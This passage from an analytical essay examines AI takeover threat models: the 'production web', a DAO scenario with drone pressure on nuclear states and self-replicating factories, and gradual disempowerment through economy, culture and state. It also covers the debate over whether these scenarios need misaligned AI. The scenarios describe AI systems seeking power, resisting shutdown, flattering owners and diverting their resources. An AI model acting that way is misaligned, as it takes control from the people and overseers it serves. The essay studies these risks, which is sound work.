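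Dependence could protect the companies even if they had no defences. Critch and Russell mention ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest other food and end up guarding the trees. People who get their food and water from the web would have a similar reason to keep it running. Version 1c relies on this, since the government holds back partly because people would starve. In their own retelling, Critch and Russell call the facilities "secure" and necessary for basic needs, but don't say they are well defended. Their best case is an orchestrated shutdown that leads to decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine. In that case the companies don't have to resist anybody. The worst cases are that humanity dies out before it can organise a defence, or ends up in a military conflict with the companies. A company that fights its own shareholders to stay in operation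 has a takeover goal, even if its only final goal is to produce more cement.

Political resistance is a middle course. Critch and Russell note that people built the fossil fuel industry but now find it hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulation. Software that learned from business leaders might lobby as they do. Such lobbying is a familiar kind of power-seeking, and governments sometimes overcome it.

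The resources could run out without any hostile aim. One factory takes water from a river because water is cheap, another buys farmland because it is flat, and neither has an objective that concerns the people downstream. That missing objective matters because an AI system that cared about its owners' survival would presumably notice that they were running out of water. This is one reason Christiano and the researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Carl Shulman think the story depends on misaligned AI after all.

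The table gives the weakest goal that would produce each step in versions 1a to 1c.

| Step | Weakest goal the AI systems need | What else the step depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Companies adopt the software | None | Managers and owners who want profit |
| The software runs staff and projects | Local objective | Owners who let it act without approval |
| Automated companies trade mostly with one another | Local objective | Customers who choose the fastest supplier |
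| Regulators and boards lose track | Local objective | Speed, opaque payments, countries competing for business |
| Companies keep growing without staff | Standing objective | Competition that eliminates companies which stop growing |
| Companies benefit people less and less | Standing objective if people can no longer pay; takeover goal if companies were keeping them content to avoid interference | In the commercial case, competition that eliminates companies paying dividends |
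| Nobody can stop the companies | No further goal if people depend on them too much; takeover goal if the companies fight back | Failure to agree on a shutdown in time |
| Water, farmland and oxygen run out | Local objective | Companies that keep operating, with no aim that protects people |

So the slow versions can reach their ending without a takeover goal, but only if we read "appeasing" in a commercial sense and assume that dependence has the same effect as the defences. Critch's text allows this reading but doesn't require it.

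### The version with drones

Version 1d takes about two years, possibly less. On the first day, a fictional company called CoinMart launches a digital currency, GasCoin, and releases free bargaining software to encourage people to use the currency. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that look for profitable deals, arrange them by email and take a cut through automatic contracts. Five DAOs exist after one month and dozens after two. Their objectives are again opaque networks of parameters, which developers trained for productive business practices.

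Within their first week of bargaining with human companies, most DAOs realize that better bargaining algorithms would earn them more GasCoin, so they acquire computing power to develop some. By day 90, many can predict human institutions extremely well and infer private information. One DAO sets up anonymous news sites and leaks true information about companies in ways that make those companies more willing to deal with DAOs. When this succeeds, other DAOs copy it.

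A local objective is enough for the first leak. A negotiator who wants a better price from a supplier might well tell a journalist that the supplier is short of cash. The DAOs don't need a common plan either, since each can see that the method works. They do hide who runs the sites, but they hide it from the public and the companies they bargain with. It isn't clear that anyone oversees them. Version 1a has boards that worry about what the companies are doing, but 1d mentions no one who could give a DAO an order after its release. This makes it hard to ask whether the DAOs are obedient.

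Their later actions are more overtly political. In the second half of the first year, a rich DAO buys control of many real estate companies and starts to build free solar-powered homes and robotic farms. House prices fall, and the DAO gives many homeowners cars, yachts or new houses to head off regulation. Other DAOs subsidise the project because it improves their image. Meanwhile, almost everyone reads news that DAOs have selected to make the new economy look good. Human companies also give gifts and buy publicity, so a standing objective could explain each of these actions. But they are meant to stop people from using the power they still have, which is power-seeking by any ordinary definition.

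At the start of the second year, a news site announces that a DAO has persuaded every nuclear-armed state to give up its nuclear weapons. Lethal drones have visited some of the leaders to pressure them to comply. Three DAOs then begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more per day until its resources run out. If every factory occupied one hectare and none shut down, within two weeks the descendants of a single factory would need more land than the Earth has. To avoid a conflict, the three DAOs divide the planet and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors, which they fortify against one another.

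These DAOs have takeover goals. They may want power only for the sake of production, and they may not have planned a takeover when they were brokering deals by email. But threatening heads of state and dividing up their territory removes humans from control, whatever the motive. Version 1d is therefore a story about a takeover by several power-seeking agents, although no single one is responsible for the outcome.

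Replacing the DAOs with companies run by people wouldn't change this. The East India Company had shareholders, clerks and a private army, and it came to rule much of India. Humans filled every role in that conquest, which supports Critch's view that the roles matter, but the conquest clearly involved power-seeking.

Without the drones, the gifts and the selected news, it would be hard to explain why governments with nuclear weapons let the factories spread. In the slow versions, people hand over control themselves over many years and come to depend on the companies. In 1d there is no time for that, so the DAOs have to take control. A faster production web therefore seems to need more power-seeking from its AI systems, but for a shorter time, since a DAO would need to keep one aim for only 18 months. It would have to keep that aim when it moved from bargaining by email to journalism, house-building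 or diplomacy, although the story divides this work among several organisations.

Critch doesn't deny that the DAOs are agents. The essay includes fast stories partly because more decisions in them are automated, which makes them easier for computer scientists to specify in technical terms. Critch also expects any realistic version to involve several agents trading or fighting. He thinks self-copying factories are more likely with many competing powers than with one, since competition favours whoever produces faster.

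### Which remedy works at which step

Weakening competition, the agent-agnostic one of Critch's two remedies, would help most with the early steps, where the AI systems have only local objectives. A purchasing program that buys steel from the fastest mill is doing nothing wrong, and it would be strange to train it to account for humanity's place in the economy. A rule that large contracts need a human signature would slow every company down equally, so no company would lose business by complying. But somebody would have to enforce the rule everywhere, and 1c shows how countries might undercut it. Critch also admits that nobody has worked out what level of competition would be tolerable in a given industry, or what would convince its companies that a new arrangement was more cooperative than the old one.

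Critch and Russell compare the problem to food safety. A little lead in one meal does no noticeable harm, but lead in everyone's food could slowly damage the mental health of a whole population. Diners can't detect it, so the United States has an agency that tests food and requires shops to keep readable records. Critch and Russell wrote in 2023 that the country had no comparable agency for algorithms. Critch also supports a proposal for market-like competition between AI regulators, reasoning that a process that continues no matter who takes part could protect people as well as harm them.

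The agent-focused remedy, strong preferences against pushing people aside, matters more at the later steps, when a company decides whether to keep supplying people who can't pay or whether to resist a shutdown. By then nobody can change the companies' preferences, so developers would have to instil these ones during the first software boom, when they tune the objectives, business is good and the assistants appear to be doing exactly what their buyers hoped for.

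## Gradual disempowerment through the economy, culture and the state

The companies in the production web neglect people once they can do without them. Kulveit and colleagues extend this thought to nearly every large institution. We usually credit elections for decent government and consumer choice for decent products. Kulveit and colleagues think something less visible has mattered more, namely that nobody has ever been able to run an economy, an army or a church without a great many people. Their argument has six claims:

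1. Economies, governments and other large social systems respond to what people do and, broadly speaking, give people what they want. Nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They do it deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and they do it without trying, because the systems need their labour and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
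4. The systems already reward some harmful behaviour, and AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another. Money buys political influence, for example, which brings in more money, so a failure in one system can make the others worse.
6. If enough of them fail together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

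Kulveit and colleagues call an institution "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. This differs from intent alignment, which concerns an AI's motives. A supermarket chain can be aligned in their sense even if everyone who runs it cares only about money.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A dictator who despises the population still needs farmers, tax clerks and soldiers, and so can't let all of them starve. If machines could do all three jobs, the dictator would no longer have that reason to feed anyone. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states and markets have done terrible things while they depended on people. But they think this dependence limited the harm, and that we hardly notice the limit because we have never seen a society without it.

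*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2026 critique, disputes the first claim instead. If today's institutions serve people less well than Kulveit and colleagues assume, the feedback meant to correct them may already be weak, and proposals that rely on it may fail. This objection to the proposals seems right, but the main argument still holds, because it requires only that institutions serve people better now than they would if they needed no one.

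### How much people could lose

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people may grow richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks towards nothing. In the absolute version, they lose basic freedoms or struggle to get food and housing, even though the economy is enormous.

The relative version isn't obviously a catastrophe. Most of us depend on electricity companies we couldn't run, and we don't feel disempowered, because we can complain, switch supplier or vote for a stricter regulator. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people lose their influence over important decisions, and they never again have a realistic way to recover it. Depending on machines, or delegating to them for a time, does not meet the second condition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes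 further and argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, much as airline passengers choose where to go without flying the plane. So the relative version is a catastrophe only if something prevents people from changing course later.

### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. (The two can add up to more than 100 per cent because one measures spending and the other measures income.) Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to show that the economy is still mostly people making things for other people. You can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and you can pay for it because you earn one too. If AI does the work, people lose their wages and spend less, and companies have less reason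 to make what people want.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. AI could take over that judgement too, and companies would have several reasons to use it. They can copy software in minutes but need years to train an accountant. They pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for employees but face few equivalents for AI. Expecting automation can also speed it up. If a company thinks software will do its bookkeeping in five years, it stops training bookkeepers, students stop studying the subject, and the company needs the software even sooner.

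Falling wages may not give an early warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while and then collapse before AI can do every task.

The argument does not require wages to fall to zero. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Wages there converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker, while labour's share of GDP converges to zero. To take invented figures, if total pay stays at 60 while GDP grows from 100 to 100,000, labour's share falls from 60 per cent to 0.06 per cent. If computing power becomes very cheap, pay could also fall below what a person needs to live on. Economists often reply that people will always have some comparative advantage, since even a worker who is better at everything has limited time. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*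 (2026), Jan Kulveit points out that an AI's time is not limited in this way, because its owner can start another copy. People would still have a comparative advantage, but their pay could be as low as one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage.

Absolute disempowerment would come later, through competition for land, energy and raw materials. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the original paper, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in 2025 that people might first enjoy a long, comfortable period of living in luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling. Eventually some basic resource would run short. An acre that supports one family could instead hold computers that simulate millions of minds, and Duvenaud imagines the rest of society coming to see the family as "criminally decadent".

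AI systems that replace workers need only local objectives, such as designing a bridge or answering a customer. Systems that run companies for years need standing objectives, as in the production web. Neither kind of objective explains why spending would shift away from people. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that devotes almost everything to computing infrastructure and to calculations that no human understands or cares about. If people still own the companies, it isn't clear who would pay for those calculations.

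The economy also affects culture and the state. Companies buy advertising and media outlets, and they lobby governments. The tobacco industry advertised and lobbied for decades to protect a product that killed many of its customers. AI companies already have an incentive to oppose regulation that would cut their profits, and that incentive grows with their revenue.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a competition among ideas, habits and stories, which survive by spreading from person to person. A good recipe spreads because it feeds people. Harmful ideas can spread too, but they tend to disappear if they ruin the communities that hold them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and have almost died out. Ideas have always needed living people to pass them on, which has limited the harm they could do.

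If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, this limit disappears, and an ideology could flourish among machines while its human followers dwindled. Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that most of the paper's scenario reduces to other risks, but he agrees that culture without this limit is more frightening.

An early case shows that this can happen without an AI aiming for it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the texts ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that unrelated models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. No system was trying to preserve Sydney, and the character spread because people found it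 interesting and language models could easily reproduce it.

Most of the cultural mechanism requires little more than local objectives, such as an AI companion keeping today's conversation pleasant or a video generator holding someone's attention for a minute. People adopt such products because other people have limited patience and affection to offer, and those who abstain may lose touch with friends who use them. When many systems test many variations, the most addictive ones spread even if no system understands addiction. This process could start well before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that teams of people and AI assistants could outcompete people working unaided, even if the assistants distort the values in the work.

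Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the relative version by comparing humanity's future with the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them. Their absolute version includes systems that manipulate people into serving goals useful to the AI. An AI would have a use for people's obedience only if it were pursuing something over time, so such a system needs at least a standing objective.

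Davidson doubts that culture would go this far while people still have most of the money. AI might produce all the films, but people would choose which to watch. Those who fell for the worst products would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were thriving. Kulveit answered in the comments that Davidson treats people's preferences as given, when culture largely creates them. For example, anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, although he is more than ten million times richer. In the 2026 essay, Kulveit compares adults among far more capable AI systems to a five-year-old whose parents can often change what the child wants just by pointing out consequences.

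Davidson's correction works best when a mistake visibly harms the person who makes it. We can see that someone who spends sixteen hours a day with a chatbot is not flourishing. But someone who believes it is fine to hand every important decision to AI may get rich by doing so, while the harm falls on everybody decades later. Copying successful people would spread that belief. This would also affect the economy and the state, since beliefs about AI influence which purchases seem normal and which laws voters will accept.

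### The state

States need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and staff government offices. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this need explains much of what governments do for people. States that wanted productive workers and willing soldiers paid for schools and extended political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments educated their populations, and after two generations both countries became democracies. The need for staff restrains even a dictator, because a police officer can refuse to fire on a crowd.

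AI could remove all three needs. AI companies would pay most of the taxes, automated surveillance and weapons would keep order, and software would draft and interpret the law. Governments would have reasons to accept this, since rival states would be doing the same and software would replace officials who might take bribes or build a following of their own. In the relative version, crime falls, services improve and elections continue, but politicians depend on AI for advice about what to do and even about what the law is.

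Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the comparison to argue that countries should tax AI use before governments lose interest in their people. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is false of Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state has spent heavily on public jobs and subsidies for citizens. Their citizens have lived comfortably without much say in government, which looks like relative disempowerment. Norway is a harder case for the theory, because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, police and govern, so oil never made them unnecessary in the way AI might.

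Duvenaud adds a more active reason for repression. A government can tolerate people blocking roads when most of them soon have to return to work. If a third of the population has no job and can use AI to organise, the same freedom to protest could bring down the state. Any party that wins office would then feel forced to restrict protest, whatever it had promised. A universal basic income might lead to more repression, because citizens who live on shares of a fixed fund have a reason to silence one another.

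Local objectives are enough for the steps described so far. One system checks tax returns, another flags a planned demonstration, and a third drafts a clause. Obedient AI systems make the problem worse, because a human police officer's power to refuse orders was one of the safeguards.

In the absolute version, the state pursues its own survival and treats people as threats. If human rulers direct this, the result is power concentration. If AI systems direct it against everyone, including the rulers, they have a takeover goal, and the scenario now involves a plot. Kulveit suggests an alternative, in which government AI serves the institution rather than any person in it. The king decides almost none of the many things the United Kingdom does in his name, and a president could likewise end up signing whatever the system produced. A standing objective to keep the government running would be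 enough for that. But Davidson asks why officials would not notice and change the system's instructions, and why an AI loyal to the state would ignore the state's declared purpose of protecting its people. Neither Kulveit's replies nor the original paper gives a detailed answer.

### Why the three systems may not correct one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence social systems have on one another can be harmful as easily as helpful. States regulate markets and public opinion restrains states, which might help contain a failure in one system. But states also decide which contracts the courts enforce and what schools teach, and can use both powers against citizens.

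A remedy in one area can also move the problem to another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This solves the economic problem, but people who used to fund the government through their taxes now rely on it for food, which gives the government economic power over them in place of the power they had over it.

To avoid this, Davidson proposes that the state give everyone capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns, so that their income would no longer depend on each year's budget. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, favour a similar policy, universal basic capital, and add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate their holdings, or the inequality would return. Both plans would still need a state to enforce the rules.

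### Who would own the machines

Davidson's main objection is that humans could lose their wages and still control the economy, because they would own the data centres and the robots. If AI systems earn nothing, all income comes from capital and goes to its human owners. People who own nothing would be in serious trouble, but this would be extreme inequality among humans, with some humans still in charge.

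Growiec and colleagues show how this works in a simple model. Output is Y = F(K, G(H, AI)), where K is physical capital, H is human thinking and AI is machine thinking. Physical capital needs thinking to direct it, and G combines the two kinds. While people remain essential, they keep a substantial share of income. Once AI can do all the essential thinking, its owners can copy it onto any available computer, so thinking becomes abundant and hardware becomes the bottleneck. In the limit, all income goes to physical capital and none to human work or AI software.

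Growiec and colleagues therefore expect income to follow the ownership of hardware. Ownership is already very unequal. They cite Gini coefficients for the United States, which run from 0 if everyone has the same amount to 1 if one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* likewise expects AI that replaces labour to entrench whoever is already powerful. This supports Davidson's reading, in which a few people end up with nearly everything.

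Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument mostly answer with history. English landowners before the Industrial Revolution had land and political connections, and knew many of the new entrepreneurs, but most of the new wealth went to others. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), Beren Millidge explains that factories earned much higher returns than land and that their owners could expand them far more easily, so industrialists soon overtook the old elite. Today's shareholders might lose their position in the same way if AI creates new forms of capital.

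The comparison is good evidence that owners can lose their position, but those owners lost it to other people. For all of humanity to lose out, the new capital would have to belong to something that isn't human, or its owners would have to stop controlling it. Kings also lost power to other people. A commenter on Davidson's essay points out that British monarchs gave up power after Charles I was beheaded and James II was deposed, which resembles a violent takeover more than a gradual drift. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would fail to keep even a small income from the machines forever, and sees the danger as extreme vulnerability.

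Davidson identifies two ways to complete the argument. AI systems could own property and keep what they earn. Or people could still own the property while AI systems make the decisions and represent the owners badly.

### AI systems with property of their own

Growiec and colleagues include the first possibility in their model. At some point AI systems begin to administer their own income. Managers may grant them this authority in the hope of higher profits, or the systems may take it. They could hold the money through legal personhood, human front men or plain illegality. As long as they respect human property, two economies then grow side by side, and the human one shrinks to a vanishing share of the total. (For the population of a country, Growiec and colleagues note, it makes no difference to inequality whether the absent owners are foreigners or machines.)

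But the human economy in this scenario falls behind because it runs on human thinking, with AI as a tool at most. Davidson's investors would instead let AI run their companies without supervision and collect the profits, and their capital could grow as fast as capital owned by AI. Competition pushes people to delegate decisions, but it gives them no reason to give up ownership of their assets.

There would have to be some other reason. People might grant AI systems rights because they grow fond of them, or lawmakers might do so for convenience. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form for corporations run by AI, partly so that courts can hold somebody liable. In response to the objection that this would hasten gradual disempowerment, the paper argues that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, that governments can redistribute them, and that people will still be able to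 vote and regulate. This won't reassure anyone who accepts the argument about the state, because it relies on voters keeping the influence that the argument expects them to lose.

Even with property rights, AI systems might not accumulate much wealth. Davidson expects that cheap copying would drive their wages down to the cost of the computers they run on, leaving nothing to save. Governments could tax anything they earned above that cost. A commenter replied that competition also reduces companies' profits, yet some companies still earn more than their costs, reinvest the surplus and gain a lasting lead. An AI could also claim extra computers for itself as a business expense, which would make its consumption hard to tax.

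This route needs AI systems with aims that outlast a task, such as growth or the completion of some vast calculation. A program that finishes its work and stops has no use for savings, so its money would go unspent and wouldn't redirect the economy towards its own ends. Kulveit accordingly asks economists to state whether the AI systems in their models own capital and have preferences. An AI owner doesn't need a takeover goal as long as it respects other people's property. It does need one in the further scenario that Growiec and colleagues end with, in which AI disregards human property rights and seizes all the capital.

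### AI systems that spend for people

On the second route, the law never changes. People still own the shares, but AI systems decide what to buy, where to invest and which suppliers to use. Suppose an investor's AI diverts 2 per cent of the portfolio each year to projects that the investor would not endorse if they understood them. After fifty years, the investor has about 36 per cent of what they would otherwise have had. This could happen without any theft if the AI pursued a measure of success that its owner accepted in the first year and never looked at again.

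Advisers that pursue a local objective every quarter could produce this result, but only if their errors lean the same way. If one adviser buys too many chip factories and another too many orchards, the mistakes largely cancel out, and the economy stays roughly where its owners would want it. A lasting drift away from people requires the advisers to share a bias, or some process to keep favouring the ones that err in a particular direction.

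Davidson thinks the advisers would have to be quite badly misaligned for this to go unnoticed, because a truthful one would tell its client. It is disputed whether that makes the whole scenario a story about misaligned AI. But Davidson also constructs the strongest version he can, and finds it more convincing than he expected. In this version, about twenty leading AI companies compete for customers, many of whom prefer an AI that flatters them. People come to think it reasonable for AI systems to spend some resources on whatever they like. Objecting sounds like an insult to everyone else, and the people who object also use AI less, so their share of wealth falls. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that keep more than 99 per cent of the value for their own purposes. These systems don't seek power, but they have lasting wants, so this version also requires standing objectives.

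The best argument that losing wages would lead to losing capital may be one about the state. Kulveit observes that a property right is often just a row in a database that a government or company maintains, and that it is worth something only while someone powerful enforces it. Davidson replied that this is already true. Another commenter, answering on Kulveit's behalf, pointed out that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. People without wages would all be in the pensioner's position, and they could not threaten to stop work if the government failed to protect them. Losing wages would not transfer anyone's capital to a machine, but it would make that capital much easier to take. Anyone making this argument still has to explain why an AI, rather than another human, would take it.

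### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the scenario leaves out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička expects society to split into "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or freedom because of it. The mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval large enough to redirect its development, which Jedlička calls a social singularity. Not every country would follow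 the same path, since the European Union and China have very different institutions from the United States.

Kulveit and colleagues consider why people might fail to stop the process. The benefits come before the harms, and each person, company and government has a reason to accept them. Limits on AI would reduce those benefits, and the greater the reduction, the harder companies would try to evade the limits. A country that kept people in charge might fall behind, leaving the strongest economies in countries whose citizens had the least influence. How much this matters depends on how strong the competition is.

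Davidson finds it hard to believe that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose everything when they could ask a truthful AI what was coming. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier. One commenter who defended the paper answered that leaders might knowingly choose to stay rich and powerful for a century and leave everything after that to their AI. If enough of them did so, others would have to follow to keep up. Even leaders who want to cooperate may not agree on how to share the benefits.

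Jedlička's examples are less encouraging than they first appear. The British government sent soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking a capital crime, and the looms remained in use. The writers won limits on the use of AI by withholding work that the studios still needed, but strikes stop working once nobody needs the strikers. Resistance therefore has its best chance early, but that is also when goods are getting cheaper and wages may be rising. Subramanyam Sahoo argues that delegation itself makes people less able to resist, in a 2026 paper that *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* summarises.

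Jedlička also concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that the gradual scenario might unfold for a long time before unrest broke out. So the objection weakens the claim that a decline would be smooth and worldwide more than the claim that it would happen at all. Duvenaud expects plenty of unrest and thinks governments would suppress it.

But if a revolt fails because automated police obey the government, the people who command the police still have power, and the result is power concentration. The rulers lose control as well only if the police stop obeying them or if the rulers never give the order that would save them.

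## Whether these scenarios depend on misaligned AI

Rulers who were about to lose everything would presumably give the order that saved them, if they knew they had to. They could find out by asking an honest and very capable AI where events were heading. For this reason, several AI safety researchers doubt that the production web or gradual disempowerment could run to the end unless something had gone wrong in the AI systems themselves. Their argument has three premises:

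1. The people who run the leading states and companies do not want to lose control.
2. AI systems with intent alignment would truthfully warn these people that they were about to lose it.
3. These people are few enough to agree on a response and strong enough to enforce it.

If all three are true and everyone loses control anyway, the AI systems must have been misaligned. Even if this argument is right, aligned AI could still lead to a dangerous concentration of power, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) expresses doubt that we could trust any human with that much power. The objectors accept this. They expect any AI catastrophe to involve either misaligned AI or power concentration.

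### The executive that skips its meetings

In a comment on Critch's 2021 essay, Vanessa Kosoy objected that the management assistants and DAOs in the production web are not aligned with their own users and owners, so the story describes many instances of the usual alignment failure. Christiano agreed, and went through the plot asking what an aligned chief executive would do at each point. He asked why the software wouldn't explain the situation to the directors when they began to worry that the company was merely appeasing people, and why, when food and oxygen ran short, it wouldn't work as hard to secure them as it did to secure electricity for its factories. An aligned company would also automate completely, trade with the other automated companies and produce about as efficiently as they did. Christiano couldn't find the point at which it would turn its resources against its own shareholders.

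Critch answered with a more detailed story. At first the software meets regularly with the board, which keeps its decisions close to what the directors want but slows the company down. The directors then tell it to act without them. It accurately warns them that its decisions will suit them less well, they tell it to go ahead anyway, and it follows their instructions. Each board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards never agree to stop, and antitrust law may forbid such an agreement.

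Christiano replied that it was still misaligned. He considers two cases central examples of what alignment research tries to prevent: an AI that keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting ever further from what the owner really wants, and an AI that takes its owner's property and won't return it on request.

Critch prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree, partly because tiny shortfalls can add up over a million decisions. Christiano doesn't object to that, so they must disagree about something else. Another reader suggested that it is how much work it takes to check and correct the software. If a small team could fix it in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and the real problem is competition that makes even that delay too long. If fixing it would take much of the effort that went into training it, it was badly misaligned.

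Critch's story explains well why directors would see fewer decisions. It doesn't explain why shareholders stop receiving dividends, since allowing software to act quickly doesn't allow it to ignore the owners. Nor does it explain why software whose only fault is acting too quickly would fail to detect that its directors had no water. Critch's best reply is that the software does detect this but can't help, because a company that stopped draining the river would lose to one that continued. That reply may show that the software isn't misaligned, but it makes the whole story depend on whether companies and governments could agree to stop.

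### Aligned with whom?

Whether gradual disempowerment requires misaligned AI depends more on what "aligned" means. Replying to Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit proposed a standard close to ordinary usage: an aligned AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. By that standard, Kulveit thinks, the convincing versions of the scenario need no misaligned AI and don't end in power concentration. If "aligned" meant carrying out what all of humanity would want after careful reflection, Kulveit would agree that alignment prevents the problem, but that definition nearly assumes the solution. Davidson accepted the ordinary standard and still disagreed. He worries much less about gradual disempowerment by AI that meets that standard than about AI that seeks power.

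The ordinary standard covers the developer but not the customer or the citizen. A bank's chatbot could do exactly what the bank wants and still talk people into loans they will regret. Kulveit expects companies and states, not individuals, to develop and deploy most AI, and doubts that anyone is trying to align today's systems with individual people. A co-author of the paper gave an example in the same discussion. A government deploys a slightly superhuman AI, and officials argue over whether its founding instructions should put world peace or the national interest first. The instructions end up as a muddle of both. Factions keep editing them, and the AI gradually comes to serve the growth of one power structure while everyone else loses influence. It is hard to accuse this AI of disobeying its principal when nobody can say who that is.

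In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz goes further, writing that the AI systems need not be misaligned, disobey or misunderstand their instructions, turn on people or collude against them. He calls solving alignment "Phase 1" and keeping control of machines that outclass us at everything "Phase 2", and he thinks we could succeed at the first and still fail at the second. But he adds an assumption that the original paper leaves unstated, which is that many AI systems will run with nobody in practical control of them because people who allow this will outcompete people who don't.

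That assumption makes the list harder to interpret. Suppose someone tells an AI to make as much money as possible and then leaves it alone for twenty years. The AI has obeyed its instruction, but whether it is still aligned with its owner depends on what it would do if the owner asked it to stop, or if it could see that the owner would want it to stop. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong copy argues that gradual disempowerment is exactly the kind of problem corrigibility would solve. A corrigible AI, roughly, stays open to correction by the people it works for. If every AI were corrigible, owners could change course as soon as they had regrets. Defenders of the scenario therefore have to explain why the owners wouldn't find out in time, couldn't agree on what to do, or didn't care.

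### Whether leaders would find out

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that honest AI advice is the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts that everyone would get it. Nobody wants AI to help terrorists build bombs, but a government might also forbid it to help with a protest that could bring the government down. Officials would then have AI that does whatever they say, while everyone else would have a restricted civilian version. Kulveit imagines asking such a version for help. It confirms that you are losing your influence and that only a massive reform of government would prevent this, but it offers you mental health advice because it can't lawfully tell you how to bring about that reform.

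This would leave citizens helpless, but the officials would still be well informed. If they use what they know to stay in charge, the result is power concentration, as the objectors predict. The officials would lose control too only if something kept them ignorant.

Davidson tried to construct such a case himself. In it, developers know how to make AI truthful but sell AI that flatters, because customers prefer it and honest answers make the company look bad. Unwilling to admit this, they persuade themselves that their product is honest, and soon their own staff have no more truthful AI to consult. Davidson found this coherent but not very likely. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, which may make it truthful elsewhere, and a company's employees have strong reasons to keep an honest model for their own use.

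The AI researcher Steven Byrnes raised the problem that an AI that satisfies the preferences of unwise people doesn't thereby make them wise, which he calls the "law of conservation of wisdom." This would affect leaders as much as anyone. People want to be alive in twenty years, but they also don't want to make trouble or question their cherished beliefs. An AI that helps them avoid doing so is following a real preference even if they die as a result, so a terrible outcome doesn't prove that the AI was misaligned. Developers could train AI to give more weight to what people would endorse on reflection, but then the wisdom would come from the developers, and the AI would be steering its users more than obeying them. Byrnes was undecided about how much this matters. Davidson finds it more believable that advisers would fail to warn people about a disappointing future than about their own deaths.

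Honest advisers can also be wrong, so the premise about truthful warnings holds only if the AI is competent as well as well-meaning. One commenter on Critch's essay described a variation on the flash war in which leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that sincerely try to help them but are bad at bargaining. The systems recommend hair-trigger threats, explain them openly and persuade the leaders in good faith that no disaster will follow. War then breaks out and moves too fast for anyone to intervene.

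The researcher Carl Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much control to such incompetent systems. He thought an AI that can launch nuclear weapons without human direction should also be able to forecast a nuclear war and warn people about it. The commenter was less confident. Leaders might see that AI outperforms them in many other fields and assume the same is true in this one, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Even if leaders could take back control, they might think the AI was better at fighting the war it had started.

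No AI in this example has any aim beyond serving its government, so the example shows that good intentions aren't enough to prevent catastrophe. But it requires an odd combination, in which the systems are impressive enough to earn complete trust yet unable to foresee the results of their own advice. That is more plausible in a crisis lasting hours than in a decline lasting decades, because over decades the systems could see their forecasts fail and revise them.

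### Whether they could agree on a response

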